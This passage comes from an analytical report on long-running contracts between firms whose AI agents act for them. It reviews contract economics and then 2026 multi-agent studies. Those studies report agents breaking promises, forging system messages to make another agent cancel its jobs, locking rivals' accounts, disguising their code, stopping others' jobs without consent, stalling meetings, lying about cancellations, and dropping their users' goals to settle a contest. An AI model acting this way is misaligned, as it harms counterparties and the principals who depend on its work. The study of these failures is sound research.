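If the gate never opens, the escrow provider could eventually pay the supplier $70,000 and let it keep the unfinished machine. If the supplier had spent $70,000 and could resell the machine for $20,000, it would make the same $20,000 profit as if it had finished, so it would have no financial reason to provoke this outcome. But somebody would have to check those figures, because a supplier that had spent less would make more from a breakdown than from finishing. Holding $100,000 for sixty days also costs the buyer about $1,300 if it borrows at 8% a year.

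### What the specification leaves out

Software can find some mistakes in a commitment before anyone relies on it. Chopra and Singh show how to detect commitments that can never be violated, often because the writer left out a deadline. They also show how to detect commitments that are impossible to keep, such as a promise to deliver every item in the catalogue to anyone who pays for one item. But these checks examine only the commitments that the parties wrote, so they can't find one that the parties didn't think to include.

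The recorded events may also differ from what happened at the plant. The entry system could issue a valid pass while a parked lorry blocks the loading bay. The ledger would then show the access commitment as discharged even though the installer was still outside.

The five cases vary in how well they suit a protocol:

- **(a) Silence.** A protocol works very well here, since the request, the deadline and the fallback are all easy to specify.
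- **(b) Revisions.** A limit on rounds guarantees an end. It does not show whether the buyer's objections are reasonable.
- **(c) The test slot.** The booking system can reserve day 58 for the supplier and require its consent, or a manager's decision, to release the slot. The buyer's agent then cannot give it away on its own.
- **(d) The part.** A commitment to leave one controller for the supplier would work, but only if somebody foresaw the shortage. Without one, the agent can buy the entire stock and violate nothing.
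- **(e) The change.** The parties could agree in advance on a formula for substitute parts. If they did not, the protocol can record offers but cannot make the parties agree. Wang and colleagues' system has the same limit: if the parties never accept a change, the old contract stays in force.

### Who decides what is acceptable

None of these proposals removes the need to decide how agents should behave. Chugh and colleagues leave open who should write the rules and what should happen after a violation. The first control that Reid and colleagues list is a standard of conduct, which is itself a duty.

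The protocol also depends on duties, such as the duty not to report false events or send requests just to trigger a fallback. Firms could write more commitments against such tricks, but those would have gaps too. The parties cannot replace every legal duty, either. A Canadian firm, for example, cannot contract out of the duty to perform honestly. However, an English court may be less willing to add an implied term about site access if the contract already covers the subject in detail.

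In case (b), the parties could name an independent engineer to decide within two days whether a bracket three millimetres out of place is a defect. That would be much faster than going to court. But the engineer would need a standard. The obvious one is that the buyer may reject drawings only for genuine defects, which is the kind of open-ended duty the protocol was supposed to replace.

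## Whether long dealings need duties beyond the written terms

Firms carried out long contracts for generations before anyone proposed commitment protocols, usually with incomplete terms and little help from courts. How they did so bears on the first question that divides the four views, whether an agent should owe the other side anything the contract does not state. The evidence here comes from people and firms, and the end of the section extends it to AI agents.

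### How firms manage with incomplete contracts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery. He warned that the sample could well be biased, but later work on business relationships still starts from his findings.

Many firms traded without agreeing on terms. A buyer would send an order form with terms printed on the back, the seller would reply with a form containing different terms, and a clerk would file both. One manufacturer of printed packaging audited its orders for five days in each of four years. Depending on the year, 59.5% to 75% of the orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though the manufacturer could not sell packaging with one customer's design to anyone else.

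The businesspeople Macaulay interviewed rarely consulted the contract when something went wrong. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid the seller's main expenses, such as scrapped steel. The law would also have given the seller its lost profit. One purchasing agent explained that if you want to do business again, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other". None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers Macaulay asked about lawsuits had been involved in a contract case that went to trial.

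Buyers and sellers had other ways to keep each other in line. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers. A salesman who had to face an angry customer would also put pressure on his own firm's production staff.

Makers of special industrial machines were more careful. Three of their sales managers told Macaulay that they made sure to reach complete agreement with customers. Two said they could not take chances because each machine tied up so much of the firm's capital. The third remembered that a customer had sued a competitor for over half a million dollars because a machine was not running on time. These firms, which relied least on informal understandings, were in almost the same position as the supplier in the machine order.

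### Hold-up

The machine makers had good reason to worry about hold-up. By day 40 of the machine order, at any price above $30,000, the supplier would rather finish the machine than abandon it. Suppose the buyer now refuses to open the gate without a new price, and the two sides split the difference between $30,000 and the agreed $100,000. The supplier gets $65,000 for a machine that costs it $80,000. It accepts the $15,000 loss because abandoning the machine would cost it $50,000.

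The greater harm comes before signing, because a supplier that expects this will protect itself. It might offer a standard model that it could sell to anyone, even if that model suits the plant less well. Or it might demand most of the price in advance, which moves the risk to the buyer, since a supplier that has the money can slow down. Macaulay noticed that even a giant firm could be bound to a small supplier once production of an essential item had begun, because it had no time to find another.

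### When cooperation sustains itself

Dependence does not always lead to hold-up, because the stronger side may want to trade again. In *Relational Contracts*, a review of research on informal agreements between firms, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023) derive the condition for cooperation from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other.

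Suppose that hindering the other side brings a one-time gain of *G*. Continued cooperation is worth *v* more per period than what follows a betrayal, and after one betrayal cooperation ends for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one dollar next period. A party that hinders gains *G* now and loses *v* in every later period. Today, those losses are worth δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore sustains itself if

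δ*v*/(1 − δ) ≥ *G*

If *G* = 50 and *v* = 10, then δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 5, so δ must be at least 0.83. A more patient party, with δ = 0.95, would lose 190 to gain 50.

Whether the condition holds depends heavily on how often the parties trade. The food company could save $15,000 by letting the deadline pass and buying the rival machine. If it values money a year from now at 95% of money today and orders a machine every year, the relationship has to be worth about $800 per order to outweigh that saving. If it orders one every five years, the figure rises to about $4,400. Firms buy ingredients every week but packing machines rarely, so the prospect of future orders protects a flour mill much better than it protects the machine supplier.

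An AI agent may also lack a lasting identity. Suppose the supplier bases its trust on the agent's own record, and the agent's identity survives each period with probability *p*. When the identity disappears, perhaps because the firm has replaced the agent and opened a new account, the record disappears too, and past hindrance no longer affects the supplier's trust. Each future period counts only if the identity survives until then, so δ*p* replaces δ in the condition. With δ = 0.95, *p* must be at least 0.88. At that minimum, an identity lasts about eight periods on average. If a period is a month, a firm that gives its agent a new identity every six months could not rely on the agent's own reputation to prevent hindrance.

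Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. If each side expects the other to hinder, hindering is the best response, however much both value the future. Macchiavello and Morjaria note that people in laboratory experiments cooperate more when the condition holds, but much less than the theory predicts. They suspect that people also consider how much they would lose if they cooperated and the other side did not, which the condition leaves out. The machine supplier could lose $50,000 this way.

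### Roses without enforceable contracts

Researchers can rarely check the condition in real markets because they cannot see what a firm would have gained by cheating. Kenyan roses are an exception because growers can sell directly to foreign wholesalers or through Dutch auctions, so the auction price shows what a grower could have earned by breaking its word. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, combined customs records with a survey of 74 growers. Only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on volumes, quality and delivery schedules. Such terms would be hard to enforce anyway. If a buyer refuses to pay because the roses arrived wilted, a court can hardly inspect them months later.

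Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* states that "a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist". For a rose grower and a buyer, the temptation to cheat is greatest in the week when the promised roses would sell for the most at auction, often the week of Valentine's Day. The grower could gain the difference between the auction price and the agreed price by selling elsewhere, and the buyer could gain the agreed price by taking the roses and not paying. Together, these gains equal the auction value of that week's roses. If the relationship survives the week, its future must be worth at least that much to the two sides combined.

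By this measure, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly sales. The temptation also seemed to limit how much the firms traded. When the peak-week auction price was 1% higher than expected, the quantity traded fell by about 0.94%, which kept the total temptation almost constant.

A harder test came in January 2008, when ethnic violence followed a disputed presidential election. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. They had fewer roses to sell. Although the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers, the growers' auction sales fell by about half and their direct sales by only about 16%. Direct buyers did not pay more in return. Growers that sold only to direct buyers also kept more of their workers through the violence than those that sold only at auction.

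During the violence, growers delivered most reliably in relationships of middling age. New relationships were worth less, so growers had less reason to protect them. But beyond about 500 past shipments, reliability fell again. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that a buyer with such long experience already knows whether a grower is reliable, so one missed delivery would not change its mind. If they are right, a long record of good conduct is reassuring but can also weaken the incentive to keep behaving well.

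### Near a known final step

The condition above assumes that trade has no fixed end. If both sides know which period is the last, a self-interested party takes the 50 in that period because it has no future cooperation to lose. The other side foresees this, so neither has future cooperation to lose in the period before. By the same reasoning, cooperation fails in every earlier period too.

Even a party that believed its partner would cooperate to the end would stop cooperating before the last period. With δ = 0.95, six more periods of cooperation are worth 50.3 today, slightly more than a gain of 50 from stopping, but five more are worth only 43.0.

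A single contract always has a final step. Once the packing machine has passed its test, the food company needs little more from the supplier and might delay payment. After the company pays, the supplier has less reason to come back and fix a loose guard. Future orders can solve this problem only if both sides expect them.

People do not fully follow this logic. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) set up a laboratory market in which seven buyers and ten sellers traded for exactly 15 rounds. A buyer offered a price and asked for a quality from 1 to 10. The buyer earned ten times the quality minus the price, and higher quality cost the seller more. In the main version, nobody enforced the requested quality. A seller who had accepted a price of 40 could deliver a quality of 7, giving the buyer a profit of 30, or a quality of 1, giving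 the buyer a loss of 30.

Quality averaged 6.9, whereas it would have been 1 in every round if all the participants had been selfish and had known that the others were too. Buyers punished poor quality by ending the relationship, and 62% of trades took place between pairs who stayed together for more than one round. Quality dropped sharply in the final rounds. The usual explanation is that some people respond to a generous price with good quality even when they have nothing to gain, and that selfish sellers imitate them to keep a good customer but stop when few rounds remain.

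Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, repeated the experiment with ten buyers and only seven sellers. Sellers could leave for a better offer, and relationships of six rounds or more fell from 45% of trades to 23%. But average quality barely changed, at 6.7, partly because buyers paid more. In another version, participants got new identity numbers every round, so nobody could recognise a former partner, and quality averaged 4.9. This version is the closest experimental equivalent of an agent with *p* = 0. Reputation cannot explain why quality stayed above 1, so Brown and colleagues attribute it to sellers who felt they should give good quality for a good price.

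### Performing only to the letter

In Frydlinger and Hart's model, shading is grudging performance that damages a deal without breaking it. Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested for it in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), another laboratory study of buyers and sellers.

Buyers chose between two kinds of contract before anyone knew the seller's costs. One fixed the price. If costs were high, that price could not cover them and there was no trade. The other set a price range, and the buyer picked a price within it once the costs were known, so trade could always go ahead. Sellers then chose between normal and low quality. Low quality cost them slightly more, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it.

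Sellers shaded much more often under the flexible contracts. A seller who had hoped for a price near the top of the range could resent one near the bottom, while a fixed price gave sellers little reason to be disappointed. Many buyers therefore chose the fixed price, even though it meant losing some trades.

That is a problem for anyone who wants contracts to leave more terms open. But some of the businesspeople Macaulay interviewed complained that a carefully planned contract gets you "performance only to the letter", and they feared having to perform their own side that strictly. The two findings may be compatible, because the buyer alone decided the final price in the experiment, whereas Macaulay's firms negotiated adjustments with people they expected to meet again. Resentment seems most likely when a contract gives one side an open-ended power, such as the buyer's unlimited right to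 ask for revisions in case (b).

### Two readings of the evidence

Firms do more for each other than their contracts require. This could mean that courts should enforce such conduct because long dealings depend on it, or that courts should not intervene because firms already manage without them.

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein has made the best-known case against adding duties to the written terms. Her *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001) describes an American trade that has almost entirely opted out of the public legal system. Merchants and mills use privately drafted contract rules and take disputes to the trade's own tribunals. Mills told her that they try to work things out first and go to arbitration only if that fails. Many of the disputes that reached arbitrators were between firms that no longer intended to deal with each other.

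Bernstein had argued in earlier work that merchants follow one set of norms while they want to preserve a relationship and may want a different set once it is over. Suppose a cotton merchant regularly accepts deliveries three days late from a good supplier. If a tribunal later treated this habit as part of the contract, the merchant would lose its right to punctual delivery by being generous, and other merchants would learn to refuse such favours. Johnston calls this the "Bernstein conjecture" in *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?* The argument counts against rules like the one in the UNIDROIT Principles that binds parties to the practices they have established between themselves. A food company that knew the rule might avoid always answering access requests the same day.

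Legal protection can also weaken the threat that sustains informal cooperation. In *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, Falk, Huffman and MacLeod studied a market with incomplete contracts and repeated dealings. Workers performed much worse when there were barriers to dismissing them, because firms could no longer use dismissal as an incentive.

The case for legal duties is strongest where relationships end or were never worth much. According to Macaulay, dealers' claims that a manufacturer had wrongly ended their franchise were perhaps the most common business contract cases to reach the appeal courts in 1963. A car dealer could be left with a showroom lease and tools that fitted only Plymouths, so it had a large loss to recover and no future orders to put at risk by suing. Informal norms also give little protection to a party that the other side can easily replace. Car manufacturers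 carefully drafted supply agreements that gave their suppliers few legal rights, if any.

The rose study also supports this reading. Growers and buyers traded without court enforcement, but only as much as their relationships could support. Macchiavello and Morjaria infer that many worthwhile direct deals probably never happen, because the relationship would not be valuable enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. Reliable court enforcement would make more of these deals possible. In the laboratory market with scarce sellers, more than 85% of trades were one-off when the experimenters enforced quality, since buyers could safely deal with anyone.

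The two readings conflict less if the law treats favours differently from conduct that the original bargain depends on. Accepting a late delivery or releasing a customer from an order is a favour, and making it a duty would discourage it. The original bargain depends on opening the gate, so a court that enforces access does not punish the food company for past generosity. Similarly, the finding about dismissal barriers counts against forcing firms to keep trading with each other, but a duty to provide access leaves the food company free to buy its next machine elsewhere.

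So the evidence fits better with enforcing a few duties that protect the existing deal, especially near its end, than with enforcing flexibility in general. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared firms that owed such duties with firms that did not. A formalist could also point out that the cotton trade wrote its own rules rather than settle for vague standards, and that firms with AI agents could do the same.

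### What carries over to AI agents

The basic condition for cooperation should also apply when the reputation belongs to a firm. If the food company's agent keeps the installer out, the supplier will blame the food company and may refuse its next order. The company keeps its name even if it replaces its agent every month, so *p* stays close to 1.

But the firm's concern for its reputation has to affect how the agent acts. If the developer or deployer has optimised the agent to minimise the cost of the current order, the agent behaves as if δ were zero. It may save $15,000 today by spoiling a relationship worth much more. The firm also has to find out about the damage. The salesmen in Macaulay's study heard complaints in person, but a supplier's complaint about an AI agent may go to an inbox that the same agent manages.

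The counterparty also has to notice the hindrance. With δ = 0.95, *v* = 10 and *G* = 50, future dealings are worth 190, so a 27% chance that the other side notices and ends the relationship is enough to deter hindrance. Hindrance is easy to notice when roses fail to arrive, but much harder to notice with the revisions in case (b).

The findings that depend on human feelings may not carry over to AI agents. The sellers who could not build a reputation still delivered quality of 4.9, apparently out of a sense of fairness that an agent might lack. Agents also do not meet over dinner or at trade associations, as human traders do. An agent that feels no resentment would not shade, meaning it would not punish the other side by doing worse work, and this would avoid waste. But the fear of shading also discourages firms from exploiting each other, so an agent that never shades may be a safer target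 for hold-up.

A known end date could matter more for software agents than it did for the people in the laboratory, who kept quality high until the last few rounds. An agent that reasoned backward from day 60 might see no reason to cooperate on day 1. An agent with a fixed rule against hindering its counterparty would behave the same way on the last day as on the first. If suppliers knew that enough agents followed such a rule, even self-interested agents would have a reason to imitate them for most of the contract, as the selfish sellers in the laboratory imitated the fair ones.

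## Whether AI agents hinder their counterparties

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents treat one another, mostly in games and simulated workplaces. Several of the experiments described here are relevant to how a long-running contract between two firms' agents could go wrong, though none had such agents carry out a contract over weeks.

Suppose the supplier's agent asks for site access on day 40 and the installer still has none on day 47. The buyer's agent may have withheld access because that helped the buyer, which would show a tendency to hinder. Or it may have made excuses that a firmer supplier's agent would have rejected, in which case the supplier's agent was vulnerable to hindrance. Both agents may also have wanted the installer on site but failed to arrange it. Many experiments measure a mixture of these three problems.

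### Broken promises in a board game

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game in which players depend on each other's promises. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a red or blue square uses up one chip of that color. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corner squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but scores nothing if it gets stuck.

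A player that needs the other colour can ask for a promise. Red might promise to pay a chip when Blue enters a red square, in return for the same favour on a blue one. In the main version of the game, nothing enforces the promise. When Blue reaches the square, Red can keep the chip, which is worth 5 points. Keeping it may strand Blue, and is both non-performance and hindrance.

Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player could finish alone. On another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40, only Red could finish alone. Each of six models played against a copy of itself, once per board (five times for GPT-4.1). Overall, players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13% for Llama Maverick, 23% for GPT-4.1, 39% for Qwen-3-235B, 53% for Llama Scout and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

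These rates include payments that a player could not make because it did not have the chip, as well as deliberate betrayals. A weak model might run out of chips by wandering around the board, or promise chips in a colour it never had. A player that planned well would seldom run out of its own colour, because the shortest route crosses only five coloured squares. The six models are also older or smaller than the best ones available now.

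In other versions of the game, the players could negotiate a contract before the first move. For the coded contract, a separate model turned their agreement into a list of squares and which player would provide the chips for each. Once both players accepted the list, software moved the chips automatically. For the natural-language contract, a model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language one.

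Surprisingly, the natural-language contract did worse than no contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, and each player needed two, so the players still had to make further deals during the game. With natural-language contracts they proposed fewer deals (1.4 per game, against 3.0 with coded contracts) and accepted fewer (0.7 against 1.4). When an agent turned down a deal, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. The agents apparently treated an incomplete contract as a reason to refuse help that it did not mention, although both of them needed that help. This suggests a risk in having agents owe only the agreed terms, though a formalist could fairly answer that the most precise contract did best.

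The game also shows how agents use a stronger position. On the boards where only Red could finish alone, the coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. In 49% of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares. But when the players bargained over points instead of squares, on 39% of such boards only one player received anything. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a favourable deal over squares is hard to find because the player must also plan a new route. If so, some of the restraint came from a lack of skill, and stronger models may show less restraint.

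In other experiments, agents were clearly able to keep their word. In the one-shot games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), each agent publicly announced a move that it was free to make. Agents still broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, mostly for their own benefit. In most of these cases, their written reasoning showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise.

How often agents break promises depends heavily on the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracked promises over ten rounds. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone, GPT agents broke 97% of their promises in the first round and 5% in the last. In a volunteer game, where someone must bear a cost for the group, the rate rose from 10% to 33%. A firm therefore can't look up a single promise-breaking rate for the model it is about to deal with.

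*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) comes closer to commercial practice, since its contracts run over time, depend on events and leave gaps. The agents broke these contracts when it was convenient. They also left out contingencies they could have included, so being easy to draft did not by itself make the contracts complete.

### Giving way and interfering

Case (d) involves no promise, so promise-keeping is not much of a guide to it. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether an agent gives up part of a scarce resource that another agent needs, which is closer to case (d). They tested five models in every pairing.

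In one test, an agent had six 18-minute jobs on a shared computer cluster and barely enough time to finish them. A second agent then arrived with six three-minute jobs and could finish none unless the first agent gave up a place. The instructions did not mention sharing or competing. The first agent gave up 21.9% of its jobs on average, with models ranging from 16.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33.9% for Grok 4.3.

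In another test, two purchasing desks belonged to the same department. One held the whole budget of $12,382 and needed $12,245 for its six items. The other had no money and needed $1,987 for eight items. The first desk could pay for the other's entire list by giving up one of its own items, and did so in 11.9% of sessions.

A third test involved capacity on a software-testing service. Agents gave up at least as much by helping there, but they helped in 80.6% of sessions. GPT-5.5 helped in 95% of these sessions and 3% of the purchasing sessions. The instructions may explain the difference. The purchasing agents were told to complete their "assigned purchasing task end to end", while the others were told to do whatever the situation called for. Cassel and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this wording. If it was the cause, ordinary instructions such as "keep critical spares in stock"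 may largely determine how far an agent accommodates a counterparty.

An agent that kept its place in the queue was not hindering anyone in a way the law would normally recognise, because it had arrived first and owed the other agent nothing. The results are better evidence of how often an agent would leave a controller for the supplier purely out of consideration, which seems to happen too rarely to rely on.

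In a follow-up to the purchasing test, whether Claude Opus 4.8 helped also depended on how the other agent was labelled. It helped in 55% of sessions when the other agent was labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, and in 20.6% when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. The model actually behind the label made no significant difference. A supplier might therefore get worse treatment because of the software it had bought, or might get better treatment by mislabelling that software.

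Some agents went further and tried to cancel, delay or otherwise change the other agent's jobs. They made 153 such attempts across 500 runs of the queue test, and the cluster's permissions blocked all of them. Gemini also sent ten forged system messages telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. It made 222 of the 273 tampering attempts of any kind, a total that includes agents' tampering with their own jobs. Gemini tried some form of tampering in 61% of its runs as the waiting agent, while no other model did so in more than 11% of its runs in either role.

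Every model tampered more often when it was the one waiting, as the supplier is on day 40 of the machine order. A supplier's agent about to miss its deadline might be more likely to cheat than a buyer's agent that can wait.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents whose permissions did let them interfere. Agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and each agent could stop the others' jobs. On average, the GPT and Qwen models stopped others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Another model judged whether there was consent, and its judgments were not checked against people's. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work in total than runs without it. Similarly, in case (c), giving the test slot to another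 supplier might raise the total benefit while leaving the machine supplier with nothing.

The most hostile conduct occurred in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code.

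Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before restoring their access, so the more capable models were not always gentler.

These agents had goals that could not all be met, whereas the food company and the supplier both want a working machine when they sign. The two companies' interests conflict in a similar way only once the $85,000 rival appears. But the mistaken suspicion could arise in any deal. A supplier's agent that mistakes a slow reply for sabotage might retaliate against an innocent buyer. Principals can also lose out when agents make peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest,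 and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for.

### Failures among honest agents

Agents often fail to reach agreement even when they are all trying to. Chugh and colleagues had a professor's agent schedule a staff meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants, who had few free times in common. All the agents were honest. The researchers ran each of two setups ten times. In one, every agent used GPT-5.4, and in the other, the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8.

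At first, each agent handled each of its conversations separately. With five assistants, the GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in 30% of runs, and the group with the Opus professor never did. The Opus agent often began sensibly by asking everyone when they were free, but it couldn't combine the answers because it couldn't see one conversation while replying in another. When agents with the same intentions could see all their conversations together, success rose to 50% with GPT-5.4 and 90% with the Opus professor.

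Agents also send each other too many messages. In a separate test with one student and one professor, two GPT-5.4 agents exchanged an average of 162 messages to book one meeting, largely because they kept acknowledging each other after the booking. An agent could easily miss a request for site access among that many messages.

An agent that seems to disregard a request may not have the message in view. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people worked on a shared food order or booking, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time. The final order matched the request in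 56% to 68% of the runs where that agent had the message in view, compared with 19% to 36% of the other runs.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases, blocking the agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. Unread messages therefore explain only part of the failure.

Agents can also go silent without a motive. In the shared-budget test, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In a simulated clinic, the test software shut down any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. One GPT model often triggered this rule, and at least 63 urgent patients then called back an agent that no longer answered. None of them got an appointment in time, so from their side this was case (a).

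The clinic also shows that precise instructions can help. Each patient had an agent, and the calendar was already full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70.5% of urgent patients. When information arrived over several calls, the agent handling a patient who missed out already had all the relevant facts 57% of the time but did not act on them.

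Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% with Opus 5, and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. This supports giving agents positive duties as rules of conduct, at least when the duties are this concrete.

An agent may also notice a problem and leave it to somebody else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Across the five models in the study, 84% of the gap between teams and single agents disappeared once the researchers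 accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the missed cases and tried to fix them.

Mutual reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole result, with authority to change anyone's work. These agents shared a goal and had no counterparties, but the same problem could arise inside a single firm. If the food company used separate agents for messages, bookings and documents, each could assume that another would handle the access request.

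### When one agent stalls

Chugh and colleagues' stalling agent replaced one assistant's agent in the same staff meeting. It always replied promptly, but its excuses often got a meeting postponed. The table compares how often the group booked a meeting with and without the stalling agent when the agents could see all their conversations together.

| Professor's agent | Messages | Assistants | All honest | One stalling |
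|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Private | 3 | 70% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | Private | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | Group | 3 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Group | 5 | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Private | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Private | 5 | 90% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Group | 3 | 90% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Group | 5 | 80% | 50% |

On average, success fell from 79% to 30%, though in one setup stalling made no difference. Each cell had only ten runs, so the individual figures are rough.

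The stalling succeeded in different ways against the two models. The GPT-5.4 agent often booked a time with the assistants who were free, then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. The Opus agent often booked nothing while it waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead without the missing assistant. This wait let the stalling succeed, though asking a person is usually good advice. In the successful runs, the professor's agent booked a meeting first and then asked about postponing it. A supplier's agent could do the same by keeping the day-58 slot while it asks its principal about a proposed delay.

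This agent always replied, so it would not have breached a duty to reply. It behaved more like the buyer's agent in case (b), which always requests another revision.

Agents are also vulnerable to false information. In a further test, one agent falsely told another, which already had an appointment, that the appointment had been cancelled. The lie worked in every run when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs in the configuration with Opus. Chugh and colleagues had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, so the gap may exaggerate the difference between the models. A buyer's agent could falsely claim that the plant had postponed the test.

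Cruder tricks worked less well. The agents that received Gemini's forged system messages generally recognised where they came from. Newer models also seem harder to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. But these agents could compare overlapping reports, whereas the supplier's agent may have only the buyer's word that the plant is closed.

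An agent can also make itself vulnerable through its choice of partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers bought from agents for restaurants and contractors. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The simulation ended at payment, so no seller had to deliver what it sold. If agents chose suppliers this way in real markets, a supplier known for delays would lose few orders, and reputation would do less to prevent hindrance than it does among rose growers.

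### Evidence from live trade

None of these studies reports a case in which one firm's agent hindered another's during a real contract. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired its experiment with the three programming agents, but does not describe what happened. Paliskara and colleagues mention two incidents outside the laboratory, in which groups of agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over a public wiki, but both incidents harmed outsiders rather than trading partners.

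The evidence that hindrance is rare is weak, because agents still handle few long-running contracts and a supplier that loses a week may never learn that an agent caused the delay. Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures as agents from different organisations start to share systems, and they also point to gaps in the evidence about such failures.

### What short games leave out

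Even experiments on long-term relationships use short interactions. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes tasks on long-term relationships in which two agents lend money, put down deposits or play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A game lasts ten rounds, a series of loans eight, and a negotiation five. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) studies hold-up directly, but in a one-shot game.

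Short games could make agents look worse than they would in a real deal, because reputation hardly matters in them and a partner has little chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the buyer's agent has a 30% chance of overlooking any given message. In a game with one message, the supplier fails 30% of the time. In the machine order, the supplier's agent could ask every day from day 40 to day 45, and the chance of all six messages being overlooked would be less than one in a thousand.

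That calculation assumes that failures are independent. If the buyer's agent classifies every "access notice" as needing no reply, asking six times is no better than asking once. One-shot games provide no way to distinguish an occasional lapse from a fixed misunderstanding, and the difference matters much more over sixty days than in a single exchange.

Short games could also make agents look better than they are. An agent with a 1% chance each day of blocking the other side would seem safe in a ten-minute test, but it would have about a 45% chance of doing so at least once over sixty days. Real deals also change in ways that most games do not, so an agent that behaved well on day 1 might behave differently once a cheaper machine comes onto the market.

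Another limitation of CT-Bench is that each model played only against a copy of itself. Two firms will often use different models, and the labelling test suggests that agents may treat other models differently from copies of themselves.

A closer test would have agents from two developers handle a simulated order lasting several weeks, with half-built goods, a few test slots and the chance to repeat requests. Researchers could make a cheaper rival machine available in half of the runs. If the buyer's agent left more access requests unanswered in those runs, poor coordination alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

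## Whether hindrance can be detected from records

If the installer is still outside the gate on day 47 of the machine order, the supplier has only messages, timestamps and a schedule as evidence. The supplier can often use these to prove that the buyer's side delayed the work, and by how many days. Proving that the buyer's agent caused the delay to gain something is much harder and usually takes evidence that only the buyer has.

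### From a missed step to an explanation

An investigation needs a duty that somebody can check, such as the commitment protocol's two-day limit for offering site access.

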